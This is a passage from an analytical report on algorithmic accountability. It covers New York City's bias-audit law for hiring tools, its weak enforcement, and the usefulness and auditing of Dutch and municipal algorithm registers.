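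The study covers one vendor, whose games may not resemble résumé screening. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the job and did not know how each employer used the recommendations. But the arithmetic applies to any audit that merges jobs, and DCWP's own worked example for vendors appears to merge data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require a separate calculation for each position. Some New York employers have published audits by job, but in 62% of audits the position is unclear, so an applicant cannot look for her own job.

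### Decisions outside the software

Even a careful ratio for one job covers only the software, while people also make decisions before and after it runs. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), a wider audit of Barcelona's public job agency, Barcelona Activa, followed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Agency staff chose search terms, ran them through a commercial platform, reviewed the profiles it returned and drew up shortlists for employers.

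Men and women did equally well overall, but within the middle salary range women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the men's rate, just under four-fifths. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An audit under the New York law would not detect this absence, because it does not cover age and starts with the people already in the data.

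The Barcelona results mix the effects of the platform with those of staff decisions, so they do not show that the software was at fault. Galdón-Clavell, who founded Eticas, had no data on candidates' qualifications, and 24% of the records did not list gender. The vendor had not told the auditors or the agency using the platform how it matched or ranked candidates.

### What auditors could see, and who paid them

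New York's auditors had similar trouble with vendors. The law makes employers responsible for complying, but vendors often hold the data. *Auditing Work* draws on interviews conducted between July 2023 and January 2024 with 17 people who worked with the law. One auditor said getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to compliance and described having to be aggressive to get the records. Others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from getting the data they needed.

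Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least have black-box access, which means they can submit applications of their own choosing and see what the tool does with them, without needing to see the code. The law does not require this. An auditor can meet its requirements with a spreadsheet of past results, without touching the software, in which case the audit depends on whoever prepared the spreadsheet. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewee denied ever doing so, and the interviews contain no proven case, but a reader of the published summary could not detect it.

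Galdon Clavell and González Sendino regard their clients as committed to accountability, but they too worry about relying on data the audited company supplies. They suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and run each one with its developers and auditors to check the data. Tax authorities also use random checks, because nobody can be sure of avoiding one even though most people will never face one.

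Auditors also disagreed about what independence meant. Many had audited companies they already worked with, and some sold advice on data or AI policy alongside the audit. Two of them found the advice more lucrative than the audits. Two others pointed out that American law forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit. One auditor defended close cooperation, saying that clients needed better data practices before anyone could audit them properly. That may be true, but close cooperation also gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Interviewees reported that some employers had done early audits in-house and treated another department as independent, although under the city's rules nobody who works for the employer counts as independent.

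### Broad claims from narrow audits

Companies still drew broad conclusions from their audits. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard, based only on test data, that marked every result green for "clear". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

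Such claims are the best evidence so far for the fear that weak audits would lend products credibility, although nobody has shown how many employers or applicants believed them. Some auditors tried to do more. Lam, Lange and colleagues, who have published audits under the law, thought a purely mathematical view of bias was insufficient. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), they added checks on a company's governance and its risk assessment.

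Several of Gerchick and colleagues' ten recommendations respond to these defects. Besides central collection and stronger enforcement, they want audits in a standard, machine-readable format that includes the tool's version, the date it was first used and the period the data cover. Auditors would explain how they combined or filtered the data, and would measure gaps across the whole range of scores instead of only at the median. They would also examine characteristics such as disability, pregnancy and age. Employers would have to name the people who reviewed the results and describe how the company decides what to do about the results.

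More detailed audits would still have problems. People might leave questions about disability or pregnancy blank even more often than questions about race, and splitting the results by job makes the groups smaller and the ratios less stable. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals would be hard to carry out.

### The case for a narrow audit

Defenders of the law can reply that even a narrow audit gives applicants more than they had before, when city law did not require employers to publish any figures on how their screening software treated different groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list the law's faults but still call it "an important step". An interviewee in *Auditing Work* compared it to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones.

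The reply is persuasive when an audit uses one employer's own records, names the job and has few applicants whose demographic data is missing. A ratio of 0.6 in such an audit gives an applicant, a journalist or a lawyer a specific question to put to the employer. Even the poor audits were of some use to researchers, who could not have documented the pooled data or random scores if the companies had published nothing. The reply is much less persuasive when an applicant reads an audit built on random scores and concludes that the tool is fair.

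Auditors disagreed about how much a published ratio would help an applicant who had lost a job because of a biased tool. One thought it could be the basis for a lawsuit or an investigation, but another thought the applicant would face an impossible burden of proof in bringing a complaint to the city.

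## Who read the disclosures and what preparing them changed

Just over 10,000 people visited the Dutch algorithm register in its first six months or so, about 400 a week in a country of nearly 18 million. The government gave these figures to the lower house of parliament in July 2023, after two members asked for them, and no later count appears to be public. The figures leave out separate registers such as Amsterdam's. Some of the visitors were probably civil servants checking their own entries or researchers studying the register, so the number of ordinary residents was smaller.

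The ministry could publish more about how people use the Algorithm Register. According to the register's *Cookies* page, the site tracks which pages people view, whether they have visited before and whether they leave immediately. The register's *Dashboard* (2026) gives monthly totals of participating organisations (513 in June 2026) and of the entries they have published, but these totals don't show whether anyone uses the entries.

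Even less is known about Helsinki and Amsterdam, the two founding cities. At the launch in 2020, the City of Helsinki promised that residents could influence how the cities build AI by giving feedback through the registers, and its *Get to know AI Register* page repeats the invitation. But neither city appears to have published how many people visited its register or how much feedback they sent, so nobody outside the two city governments can check whether residents used the channel. A city with impressive figures would have an obvious reason to publish them, so their absence is weak evidence that residents did not participate as much as the founders hoped.

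In May 2023, more than two and a half years after launching its register, Amsterdam sent an online survey to 200 randomly chosen members of its research panel, and 99 completed it. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* reports that 94% of them had never heard of the register. Awareness across the city may have been even lower, since people who finish a questionnaire about algorithms are probably more interested in the subject than other residents.

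After reading a short explanation of the register, 39% of respondents said they would use it and 45% were unsure. They cared more about the decisions themselves. Ninety percent wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm, and 64% wanted a say in whether the city uses one. But only 52% had known that the city used algorithms, and 40% felt entirely unable to give their views on the subject.

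One respondent pointed out that the register would help only people who already knew that an algorithm had played a part in their case. Better publicity would not solve this, because a resident who receives a fine or a refusal has no reason to open the register unless the letter mentions an algorithm. Job applicants in New York are supposed to get a notice, but they had trouble finding the audits, and few complained to the city.

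### What professional readers could do with the entries

Few citizens read court judgments or company accounts either, but publishing them is useful because lawyers and investors do. A register could work the same way if journalists, regulators and campaigners read it on everyone else's behalf. To find out whether they did, Nieuwenhuizen analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, from public bodies that write the entries and from the oversight authorities and watchdogs best placed to use them. The oversight authorities and watchdogs did not find the registers useful.

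Some of the reasons appear in *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), a presentation from October 2023, when the study had reached 20 interviews. It reported complaints that registers had no clear goal, no particular audience and nobody to monitor them. One interviewee recalled that the goal had been to let citizens verify that no unlawful discrimination was taking place, which is what Klaver's motion had asked for. The goal had since become "to facilitate more transparency about algorithms", which the interviewee thought was too vague to determine what information an entry needed.

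Interviewees also wanted different information. One found just knowing which algorithms were running useful for tracking risks. Another wanted to know how a system is structured and maintained, what checks it contains, how much energy it consumes and when the organisation plans to stop using it.

The interior ministry's own user study produced similar complaints. In May and June 2023 a researcher on the register's project team interviewed 50 people, including regulators, academics, campaigners, officials, business people and a few citizens and journalists, and watched them click through the site. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), the report on the study, counts how many people expressed each view:

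| View | People, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The register is a good initiative | 27 |
| Its goals and audiences are unclear, and it meets none of its possible goals | 31 |
| It is not yet very useful | 28 |
| The texts are hard to read and full of jargon | 28 |
| The low number of registered algorithms is a concern | 24 |
| The blank fields are a concern | 18 |
| The code itself should be public | 13 |

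Not everyone answered every question, so the remaining 22 did not necessarily find the register useful. The interviewees were talking to someone who worked on the site, which usually makes people less critical. Some of their complaints were easy to fix. For example, many people could not find the full list of algorithms without the researcher's help, and a search for *parkeren* ("to park") returned nothing while *parkeer* worked. The register had fewer than 125 entries at the time, so the complaint about numbers is out of date. The complaint about goals still applies, because adding entries does not explain what they are for.

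Bagchi's investigation for Bits of Freedom is the clearest example of a watchdog using the register. She looked up the ten largest municipalities and found 193 entries, including 66 from Amsterdam and none from Breda or Nijmegen, though Nijmegen had told its council in May 2024 that it would take part. Rotterdam had 18 entries, but its court of audit had identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms. Tilburg had registered 13 at once, none for profiling people or detecting fraud. Amsterdam still had an entry for a youth crime programme that had once used a prediction algorithm, but Bagchi could not tell from the entry what kind of algorithm was involved.

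The register gave her a partial list of algorithms and some gaps to ask about. To learn more, she used press reports and the municipalities' own statements, and filed freedom-of-information requests for their impact assessments. She needed the assessments, which set out each algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data and risks, to judge whether a municipality was obeying data protection law. Eight of the ten municipalities missed the legal deadline for answering her requests.

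Another watchdog has used the register to track political promises. The Open State Foundation (2024), which has its own five-star model for algorithm transparency, recalled that all ministries had promised a fully up-to-date register in 2025 and noted that nothing had yet come of a planned bill on algorithm transparency. This is a real use, but it concerns the register itself rather than any algorithm in it. Many of the register's most visible readers are academics who are also studying registers themselves.

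Bagchi also describes something close to what Cath and Jansen feared, a register that takes the place of something better. In 2023 a motion in Almere called for a municipal register on the Helsinki and Amsterdam model. The city's executive agreed the matter was important but chose to join the national register instead, and the motion failed. By September 2025 Almere had published one algorithm. The national register took the place of a fuller municipal one, but nobody in Almere is on record as citing it as a reason not to investigate an algorithm.

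### Mapping a welfare tool from its entry

In the most detailed test of a single register entry, de Troya and colleagues worked with eight people on Avola, a tool that an unnamed Dutch municipality uses to advise caseworkers on who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules taken from the law and does not learn from data. Its register entry was better than most. It covered the datasets, the legal articles, the complaints procedure and the caseworker's final say, and stated that the municipality had assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights.

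The researchers drew a map of the system, mainly from this entry, and asked six of the eight participants to correct it and add what was missing. Two of the six were municipal officials, two worked for civil society groups, and two worked for municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city. The other two participants, also officials, only gave interviews.

The entry confirmed that the two assessments had been done but didn't include their findings. The civil society staff wanted to know who had carried them out, when, and for which version of the software. They could not tell what happened to incident reports or how the municipality handled complaints in practice. One of the ombudsman staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

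De Troya and colleagues then used the participants' additions to work out how the system could harm someone. In one hypothetical case, a government database contains an out-of-date record about an applicant:

1. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and advises the caseworker to refuse the benefit.
2. The caseworker trusts the program because it "implements the law", and accepts the advice.
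3. The applicant complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case.
4. Nobody compares complaints across cases, so the fault goes unnoticed and affects the next applicant.

The researchers could not have found these weaknesses from the register alone. Eight people and one tool are a small basis for general conclusions, and the sample included no benefit claimants. But the participants were experts who had three hours, a map and a researcher in the room, and most readers will have none of these.

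### For whom officials should write

Peljto and colleagues report Nieuwenhuizen's conclusion that registers meant for outside accountability should be written for intermediaries, such as regulators, journalists and campaigners, who can interpret technical information and act on it for others. De Troya and colleagues likewise want governments to involve ombudsmen, journalists and researchers in designing registers, because most earlier consultation had been with the general public. They add that Rotterdam's court of audit could not determine who the city's register was for.

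Meijen and Gujela instead propose making registers easier for citizens and other non-experts to use, because they think public bodies must offer meaningful transparency to strengthen public trust. The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK, 2025) also told parliament that the register was primarily for citizens, although it increasingly served governments, regulators and researchers.

In the user study, 28 people found the entries too hard to read and 13 wanted the source code, which suggests that a single text will disappoint both groups. Some interviewees proposed separate layers of basic, more detailed and technical information. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, a summary of Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, also reports her view that the same information cannot serve every group.

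Watchdogs don't all need the same information. In the Avola workshops, civil society staff asked about the software and its risk assessments, while ombudsman staff cared more about how a decision affected the person who complained. The ombudsman staff thought a map of the system was a poor way to understand that effect.

Writing for watchdogs seems the better choice for a tool like Avola, because a claimant is unlikely to spot a systematic fault from her own case. But a more technical description alone would not have helped the workshop participants much. They wanted the assessment results, which the municipality already had on file and could have attached.

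Claimants would probably gain more from a line in the decision letter naming the specific algorithm that contributed to the decision, which eight people in the user study asked for. A support worker could then look the algorithm up in the register, as Waag's training resource *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid* advises them to do when an algorithm has affected a client. The resource warns that making algorithms visible "only matters if" citizens and the people who help them know how to use the register. It is unknown how many support workers follow this advice.

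### What officials learned by filling in the form

Officials seem to have benefited more from the registers than readers did, which is why Nieuwenhuizen called them a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations.

She argues that some boxes, such as those for a system's legal basis and risks, are hard to tick without thinking, although "box-ticking" normally means completing a form thoughtlessly. The benefit depends on the official taking the question seriously. One of her interviewees described organisations that wanted a register but did not provide the means to maintain it, so that it became "a kind of token gesture".

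Martijn van Vliet and colleagues reached similar conclusions from case studies of six Dutch public organisations, according to Peljto and colleagues. In the 2023 presentation, van Vliet divided registration into six steps, four of which come before publication. An organisation takes stock of its algorithms, classifies their risks, gathers documentation in an internal register, reviews and rewrites it for outsiders, publishes the entry and keeps it up to date.

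Van Vliet found that people in these organisations saw the register either as "just an endpoint" or as "a governance mechanism". This difference probably matters more than the design of the form. Staff who start the six steps during development may discover that a system lacks a legal basis in time to stop it. If they discover this only when completing the entry after launch, it is embarrassing, and they have a reason to word the entry to avoid mentioning it.

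The fullest account from a single organisation comes from the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), a regulator with 15 algorithms in the register. Kari Spijker, the ACM's algorithm governance specialist, said in Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026) that registration had forced staff to decide what to count as an algorithm. It had also prompted them to update and expand their internal register and to ask whether their systems were "up to standard". Nobody had previously had such a clear overview, because the ACM's directorates each supervise markets in their own way.

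The ACM describes some algorithms only in broad terms because companies under investigation could exploit the details. Outsiders therefore learn less than the staff do, even when registration works as intended. This is defensible for the ACM, and board member Martijn Ridderbos said it did not withhold anything the public should know under its criteria, though the ACM sets those criteria itself.

Ministries also used registration to find out which algorithms they were using. The economic affairs ministry (Ministerie van EZ) wanted all its organisations to finish an inventory by the end of 2025. An organisation cannot check or correct algorithms it does not know it runs, so an inventory is valuable even though it does not improve any system by itself.

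### Why the internal benefit is hard to confirm

In nearly all of this evidence, officials are describing their own conduct. The ACM's account appeared on a government website, in an article encouraging other bodies to register. Van Vliet presented as a researcher affiliated with the Dutch police, who run their own algorithms. The accounts may be true, but people rarely admit to an interviewer that they gave little thought to a form about fundamental rights.

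The number of insider accounts is also small. Of Nieuwenhuizen's first 20 interviews, six were with responsible managers in public bodies and the rest were with oversight authorities and watchdogs. She did seven more, so at most 13 were with insiders. One interviewee in the presentation predicted, "I think this disciplining effect would also apply to algorithms". This sounds more like Floridi's deterrence, in which officials behave well because people can see them, than like the effect of filling in a form. Nieuwenhuizen's article accordingly calls the effect "potential". The university's summary of her thesis makes the stronger claim that organisations often improve their algorithmic processes because they have to be open about them.

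If officials became more careful, the register may not have been the cause. The interior ministry saw growing awareness and maturity in how government used algorithms, but it attributed this not only to the register but also to a new framework for responsible use and a human rights impact assessment. It credited the EU's AI Act with making clearer which systems count as risky. The childcare-benefits scandal would have made many officials nervous even without a register.

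Rotterdam's internal evaluation is more convincing than most of these accounts because its findings are unflattering. *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering* (Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the city's rules for algorithms about a year and a half after they took effect. Staff awareness was still insufficient, and nearly every other part of the system depended on it. Teams had done a lot but recorded little of it. The human rights assessments were too optional, and the city needed to follow up more strictly on the actions that came out of them.

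In July 2023, Rotterdam had 33 algorithm applications in its internal register and had published six of them. It had classed seven as high-risk and published one of those. The city had carried out an inventory and dozens of risk checks on systems that outsiders could not look up, which suggests that much of the internal benefit does not require publication. The ACM, however, improved its internal register because the national one prompted it to. The two cases are compatible if some organisations need outside pressure to begin and others have already been prompted by a scandal. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud algorithm had caused a public controversy.

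Officials can also fill in an entry without much reflection. According to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes*, organisations can use ready-made descriptions from suppliers, such as those for software that anonymises documents. This saves time and probably makes entries more consistent. But an official who copies the supplier's text has less reason to ask whether the tool is necessary or works well in her department.

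Chappidi and colleagues (2025) raise a further concern that record-keeping can change oversight itself, because an organisation may start to manage only what the form covers and neglect the rest. The Avola case fits this concern. The municipality had registered the tool and completed a rights assessment, so its entry was in order. But when de Troya and colleagues obtained the unpublished assessment, they found that the municipality did not track error metrics. Asked how it measured errors, it had written that they happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

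The answer to this direct question about a serious risk was a guess, even though the process was designed to make officials think. A municipal employee's account suggested that the cause was a lack of expertise or resources, and de Troya and colleagues warn against dismissing such efforts as insincere. Whatever the motive, the example weakens the argument that preparing disclosures disciplines officials. A form can prompt an official to notice that nobody has counted the errors, but someone still needs the time, skill and authority to count them.

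### Whether registration changed or stopped a system

None of these accounts includes an example of an algorithm that a public body changed or withdrew because it had to be registered. The ACM asked whether its systems were up to standard but did not report that any had failed. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet listed better decision-making and risk identification among the benefits but did not name a system in which either had happened.

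Two cases come close to showing that preparing a disclosure changed a system. The first is in Rotterdam, where Wieringa and colleagues recorded that the city abandoned development of one application while its human rights assessment was under way. They did not give the reason, so the assessment may have exposed a problem or the project may have ended for lack of money. Even if the assessment did expose a problem, the city's rules required it separately from the public register, so the decision could not clearly be credited to disclosure.

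The other case is the Inlichtingenbureau, a Dutch agency that exchanges data for social services. The Ministerie van SZW, the social affairs ministry, reported 16 impactful algorithms there, down from a total of 25 the year before. It attributed the fall partly to the end of one service, but did not connect ending the service to the register.

Registration may have changed some decisions even though examples are missing. An official who discovers that a planned system has no legal basis may drop it quietly, leaving no entry to publish and no reason to tell anyone. But a government that wanted to show the benefit could describe such a case without naming the department, and years of parliamentary questions about the register have given ministries the chance to do so.

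The New York evidence is slightly stronger on this point, since some employers there have stopped using automated hiring tools. The law may well have caused these decisions, but the employers were avoiding an audit or its publication, and nobody reported an employer fixing a fault that an audit had revealed. If the abandoned tools were biased, applicants were better off without them.

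## How authorities enforced the rules

New York City can fine employers that break Local Law 144, its hiring law, whereas a Dutch public body that leaves an algorithm out of the national register risks only difficult questions from parliament. In practice, employers have faced little more risk than Dutch public bodies. By early December 2026, more than three years after the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law, no fine under it appears to have become public.

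### The state comptroller's audit

State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published an audit of DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years in which the agency could impose fines. His office called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt on DCI Consulting Group's blog, gives the fullest account of the state audit. DCI sells bias audits and carried out many of those that employers have published. It gains business if employers expect stricter enforcement, but it could be embarrassed if regulators start to examine bias audits closely. DLA Piper, which sells legal advice on the same law, gives the same main figures.

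The comptroller's staff interviewed officials at DCWP, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and its Commission on Human Rights. They also called 311, the city's information and complaints line, to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Many went to other agencies, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city did not log most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

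Complaining online was also difficult, because the instructions did not explain how to report a hiring tool. DCWP's complaint records often lacked details of what the person had alleged or how the agency had resolved the complaint.

Timko and Schmidt describe the number of complaints as "extremely low" but give no figure. If real callers fared like the test callers, only about one in four calls led to a complaint, so the low number is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. DCWP had done little to publicise the law and had not looked into why so few people complained.

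DCWP also reviewed 32 companies whose audits researchers had already found, and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have.

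The 17 potential violations are unproven, and several may belong to the same company. Still, a total of one problem among 32 companies is hard to believe. Most of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied seemed to lack a date that the law requires. If the 32 companies' audits were at all similar, even 17 is probably too low.

The choice of companies was a bigger limitation. All 32 had published an audit, so reviewing them could reveal bad audits but not employers that had published none. To look for those employers, the comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that made or used hiring software. DCWP did not routinely follow up such leads. It also did not check whether employers renewed their audits every year.

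### Why few applicants could complain

The law lets DCWP look for violations on its own initiative, but the agency mostly waited for complaints. For a complaint to lead to a correction, an applicant would have to get through several steps:

1. She learns that software assessed her. The employer is supposed to tell her, but if it breaks the law by giving no notice, she may have no reason to suspect anything.
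2. She knows that the law requires a published audit and searches for one.
3. She finds nothing and decides to complain, although the employer may be exempt because its recruiters give other factors more weight.
4. She finds the right form or phone line, and the city passes her complaint to DCWP.
5. DCWP finds out how the employer actually used the score.

An employer that posts neither a notice nor an audit is much harder to catch than one that posts a notice and a flawed audit, which give applicants something to complain about. According to DiNapoli's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, and applicants were often unaware that a tool had screened them.

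Complaints work better for violations like unpaid wages, because a worker can see that her pay is short. A rejected applicant can't tell from the rejection whether a person or a program made the decision. She also has little to gain from complaining, since a fine for a missing audit would not get her the job.

DCWP could have found out much that applicants and researchers could not. Its commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale, and can also start by requesting information. If DCWP had asked a random sample of large employers how they used their hiring software, it could have produced the first decent estimate of how many the law applies to.

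### What DCWP accepted and declined

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training and proper tracking of each complaint. It also said it would consult the technology office, review bias audits more carefully, and use interviews and software demonstrations to investigate employers.

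According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency declined to:

- research why it received so few complaints;
- set up a process for finding possible violators other than through complaints;
- fully investigate the potential violations that the comptroller's staff had identified, although it might review some of them.

The last of these is presumably the recommendation that DCWP accepted in part, since the accepted ones account for all but two of the 13.

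DCWP's claim to have found no evidence of widespread non-compliance is very weak evidence that employers complied. The agency had looked mainly at companies that had already published something, and it then rejected the two recommendations most likely to produce information about the rest. Still, DCWP was right that nobody had shown widespread non-compliance. The Cornell researchers could not, and the agency's narrow definition may exempt most employers.

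The argument from limited resources is better. DCWP also enforces consumer protection and workplace laws, and it can reasonably put workers' missing pay ahead of missing bias audits. But a study of why people don't complain would probably cost less than one serious investigation.

The accepted recommendations should help applicants whose complaints reach the agency. DCWP also agreed to monitor whether employers meet the yearly audit requirement, which could have a wider effect. Since it refused to search for violators more generally, it will probably check employers whose earlier audits it already knows about. This would still be worthwhile. Gerchick and colleagues found no later reports from 12 organisations that had 2023 reports, and DCWP could start by asking those organisations whether they still use the audited tool.

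### A stronger agency with other priorities

DCWP had less reason to leave employers alone in 2026. Sam Levine, who had run the consumer protection bureau at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of the year. WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the agency's budget, staff and technical capacity, and that the agency has a new Research and Analytics Division. Levine's early priorities included algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and worker protection.

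Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new division helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its food delivery workers. The division's head, Sam Krinsky, plans to use data analysis to strengthen wage enforcement. DCWP can now take on a big technology company and win, but the hiring law offers it much smaller sums. Wright and colleagues calculated a maximum penalty of $547,500 a year per employer, so the city would have to fine about 240 employers the maximum for a full year to match the DoorDash recovery. If DCWP ranks cases by how much money they return to workers, it will not get to bias audits soon.

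City politicians were paying more attention to AI generally. On 5 October 2026 the city council held an AI oversight hearing that the city called the first by any city, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). Levine, who spoke there, had emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech the week before, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). This was an encouraging sign for the enforcement of Local Law 144. But larger fears than hiring software also drew attention at the hearing. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, told the council that AI could end in human extinction.

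New legislation has not yet made the audit duty stricter. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Two bills that WilmerHale expects to matter for DCWP, the POWER Act and the UNCAP Act, were still pending in mid-November. The UNCAP Act would let the agency challenge an "unconscionable" business practice without first writing a rule against it. Its definition covers practices that take advantage of consumers, so it would not obviously help job applicants.

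DCWP has probably not imposed a large fine. Law firms have good reason to publicise fines, which bring in worried clients, but when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) briefed employers in August on new rules for AI at work, the New York City development it chose was the comptroller's audit, by then eight months old. DCWP may have settled smaller cases or issued warnings privately. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions as rare, not absent, and add that the agency did not check whether employers had fixed the problem.

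### Why the Dutch government declined a legal duty

The Dutch government had once planned a legal duty to register at least high-risk algorithms, which it listed among its human rights measures in a letter in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The house's later motion for compulsory registration, by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66, also called for a human rights assessment of new high-risk algorithms, Computable reported.

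The Dutch government set deadlines for registering algorithms instead of making registration a legal duty. In July 2023 it promised to register high-risk algorithms in 2025, according to the finance ministry's *Voortgang vulling algoritmeregister mei 2025* (2025). Members of the lower house asked in January 2025 whether it was time for a legal duty. Eddie van Marum, the state secretary at the interior ministry, answered on 9 September that it was not, at least for now.

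In his letter from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, he cited the register's growth, the ministries' promise, officials' greater awareness of the issue and the clarity the AI Act had brought.

Van Marum wrote that complete and correct registration depended on solid supervision, which he proposed to build in stages. The government would turn its *Algoritmekader*, a collection of rules and guidance for the responsible use of algorithms, into an auditable standard. An independent IT auditor would then report on whether an organisation met it. The organisation's leaders would answer for the report to their elected council or a similar body, and national regulators would build on that process.

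Van Marum asked the Auditdienst Rijk (ADR), the central government's internal audit service, to examine both the framework and the entries in the register. His plan was reasonable in putting checks first, because New York's experience had shown that a legal duty achieves little if nobody checks compliance. But the plan relied on a standard that did not yet exist, and his letter proposed no penalty for a public body that failed the audit or refused to register its algorithms.

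### What the government's auditors found

The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties had planned to send parliament the ADR's studies in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Overzicht te verzenden brieven in 2026* (2025). The government's digital affairs website published them on 23 October. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises the results.

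For the register, the auditors examined 37 entries from ten national bodies. Officials had nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but most of the fields about substance did not follow the register's own publication standard:

- The field for weighing up the algorithm listed almost nothing but advantages.
- The field for impact assessments was empty in two-thirds of the entries.
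- An outsider could not follow a third of the entries.

The study sampled only a small part of the register, but the ADR works for the government and the interior ministry commissioned the study, so neither had much reason to exaggerate the faults. If a third of the sampled entries were unintelligible to outsiders, the ministry's check before publication either does not cover readability or fails to catch unreadable entries.

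The one-sided entries also cast doubt on Nieuwenhuizen's view that filling in the register makes officials reflect. Officials were supposed to weigh up the algorithm on the form, but they mostly wrote down why they liked it. They may have discussed the drawbacks privately and decided not to publish them, in which case the exercise was useful to the organisation but not to readers of the entry.

The auditors could not say how many algorithms were missing, but they found one likely reason for gaps. Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms bought from suppliers, and two of them called this a blind spot. Officials were sometimes unsure whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it. The ADR advised the interior ministry to issue clear guidance, an improvement that would take little effort. Gemeente.nu pointed out that the problem matters especially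 to municipalities, which often use suppliers' software.

The other ADR study undermined van Marum's case for waiting. The auditors visited eight national bodies, including the tax authority and the benefits agency UWV, and found that six had barely known of the *Algoritmekader* beforehand. The staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex, so it existed mainly "on paper". It also focused more on AI than on other algorithms, such as automated risk selection, which picks out people or cases for closer checks. Van Marum had wanted this framework to become the basis for supervision, and the government preferred it to a legal duty, but it was still not ready a year after the government had declined to introduce that duty. The framework may yet become usable, as the ADR suggested adding a decision tree that would show officials which requirements apply to their algorithm.

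### Deadlines that nobody enforces

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have decided to introduce a legal duty in response to the ADR's findings, but it has continued to set deadlines. In July 2026, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat told parliament in *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026) that central government would register its risk-selection algorithms by the end of the year. Public bodies that use personal data for automated risk selection must also disclose this in their privacy statements, and central government bodies had agreed to do so by 31 December.

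Both measures let residents learn that an agency uses such algorithms in general. Parliament had asked for more in a motion by Barbara Kathmann and Jesse Six Dijkstra, which called on the government to tell people whenever automated risk selection had led to a decision about them and to explain how they could object. This would be more useful to most people than a register entry, because they would get the information with the decision. The government is waiting for a study of administrative law before it decides.

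Agencies can also leave out details that fraudsters could exploit. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025) expects them to be able to justify doing so. This is sensible, but someone would have to ask for the justification, and residents cannot do that if they do not know the algorithm exists.

Another request from parliament became weaker as the government carried it out. Six Dijkstra and Pieter Omtzigt had asked how the government would make a scientific standard for its models and algorithms enforceable. The government commissioned a study from Leiden University, which recommended a practical aid to reflection and discussion instead of a uniform standard or a checklist. The researchers may be right that one standard would suit such different models badly, but an aid to reflection is not enforceable. The government then told parliament that it had dealt with the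 motion.

Van Marum promised to tell parliament by the end of 2026 whether the government would require human rights assessments for certain types of algorithm. The July letter reported that existing assessments varied widely in depth, so requiring them would not guarantee their quality.

A case reported on 5 December 2026 shows how little the current system can do when an agency does not register an algorithm. The Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits office at the centre of the childcare-benefits scandal, has used an algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), citing the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, reports that the office still uses the algorithm and has not registered it. The Court of Audit criticised it in May 2025, partly because staff who look for abuse could read notes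 from conversations with parents who had accepted help.

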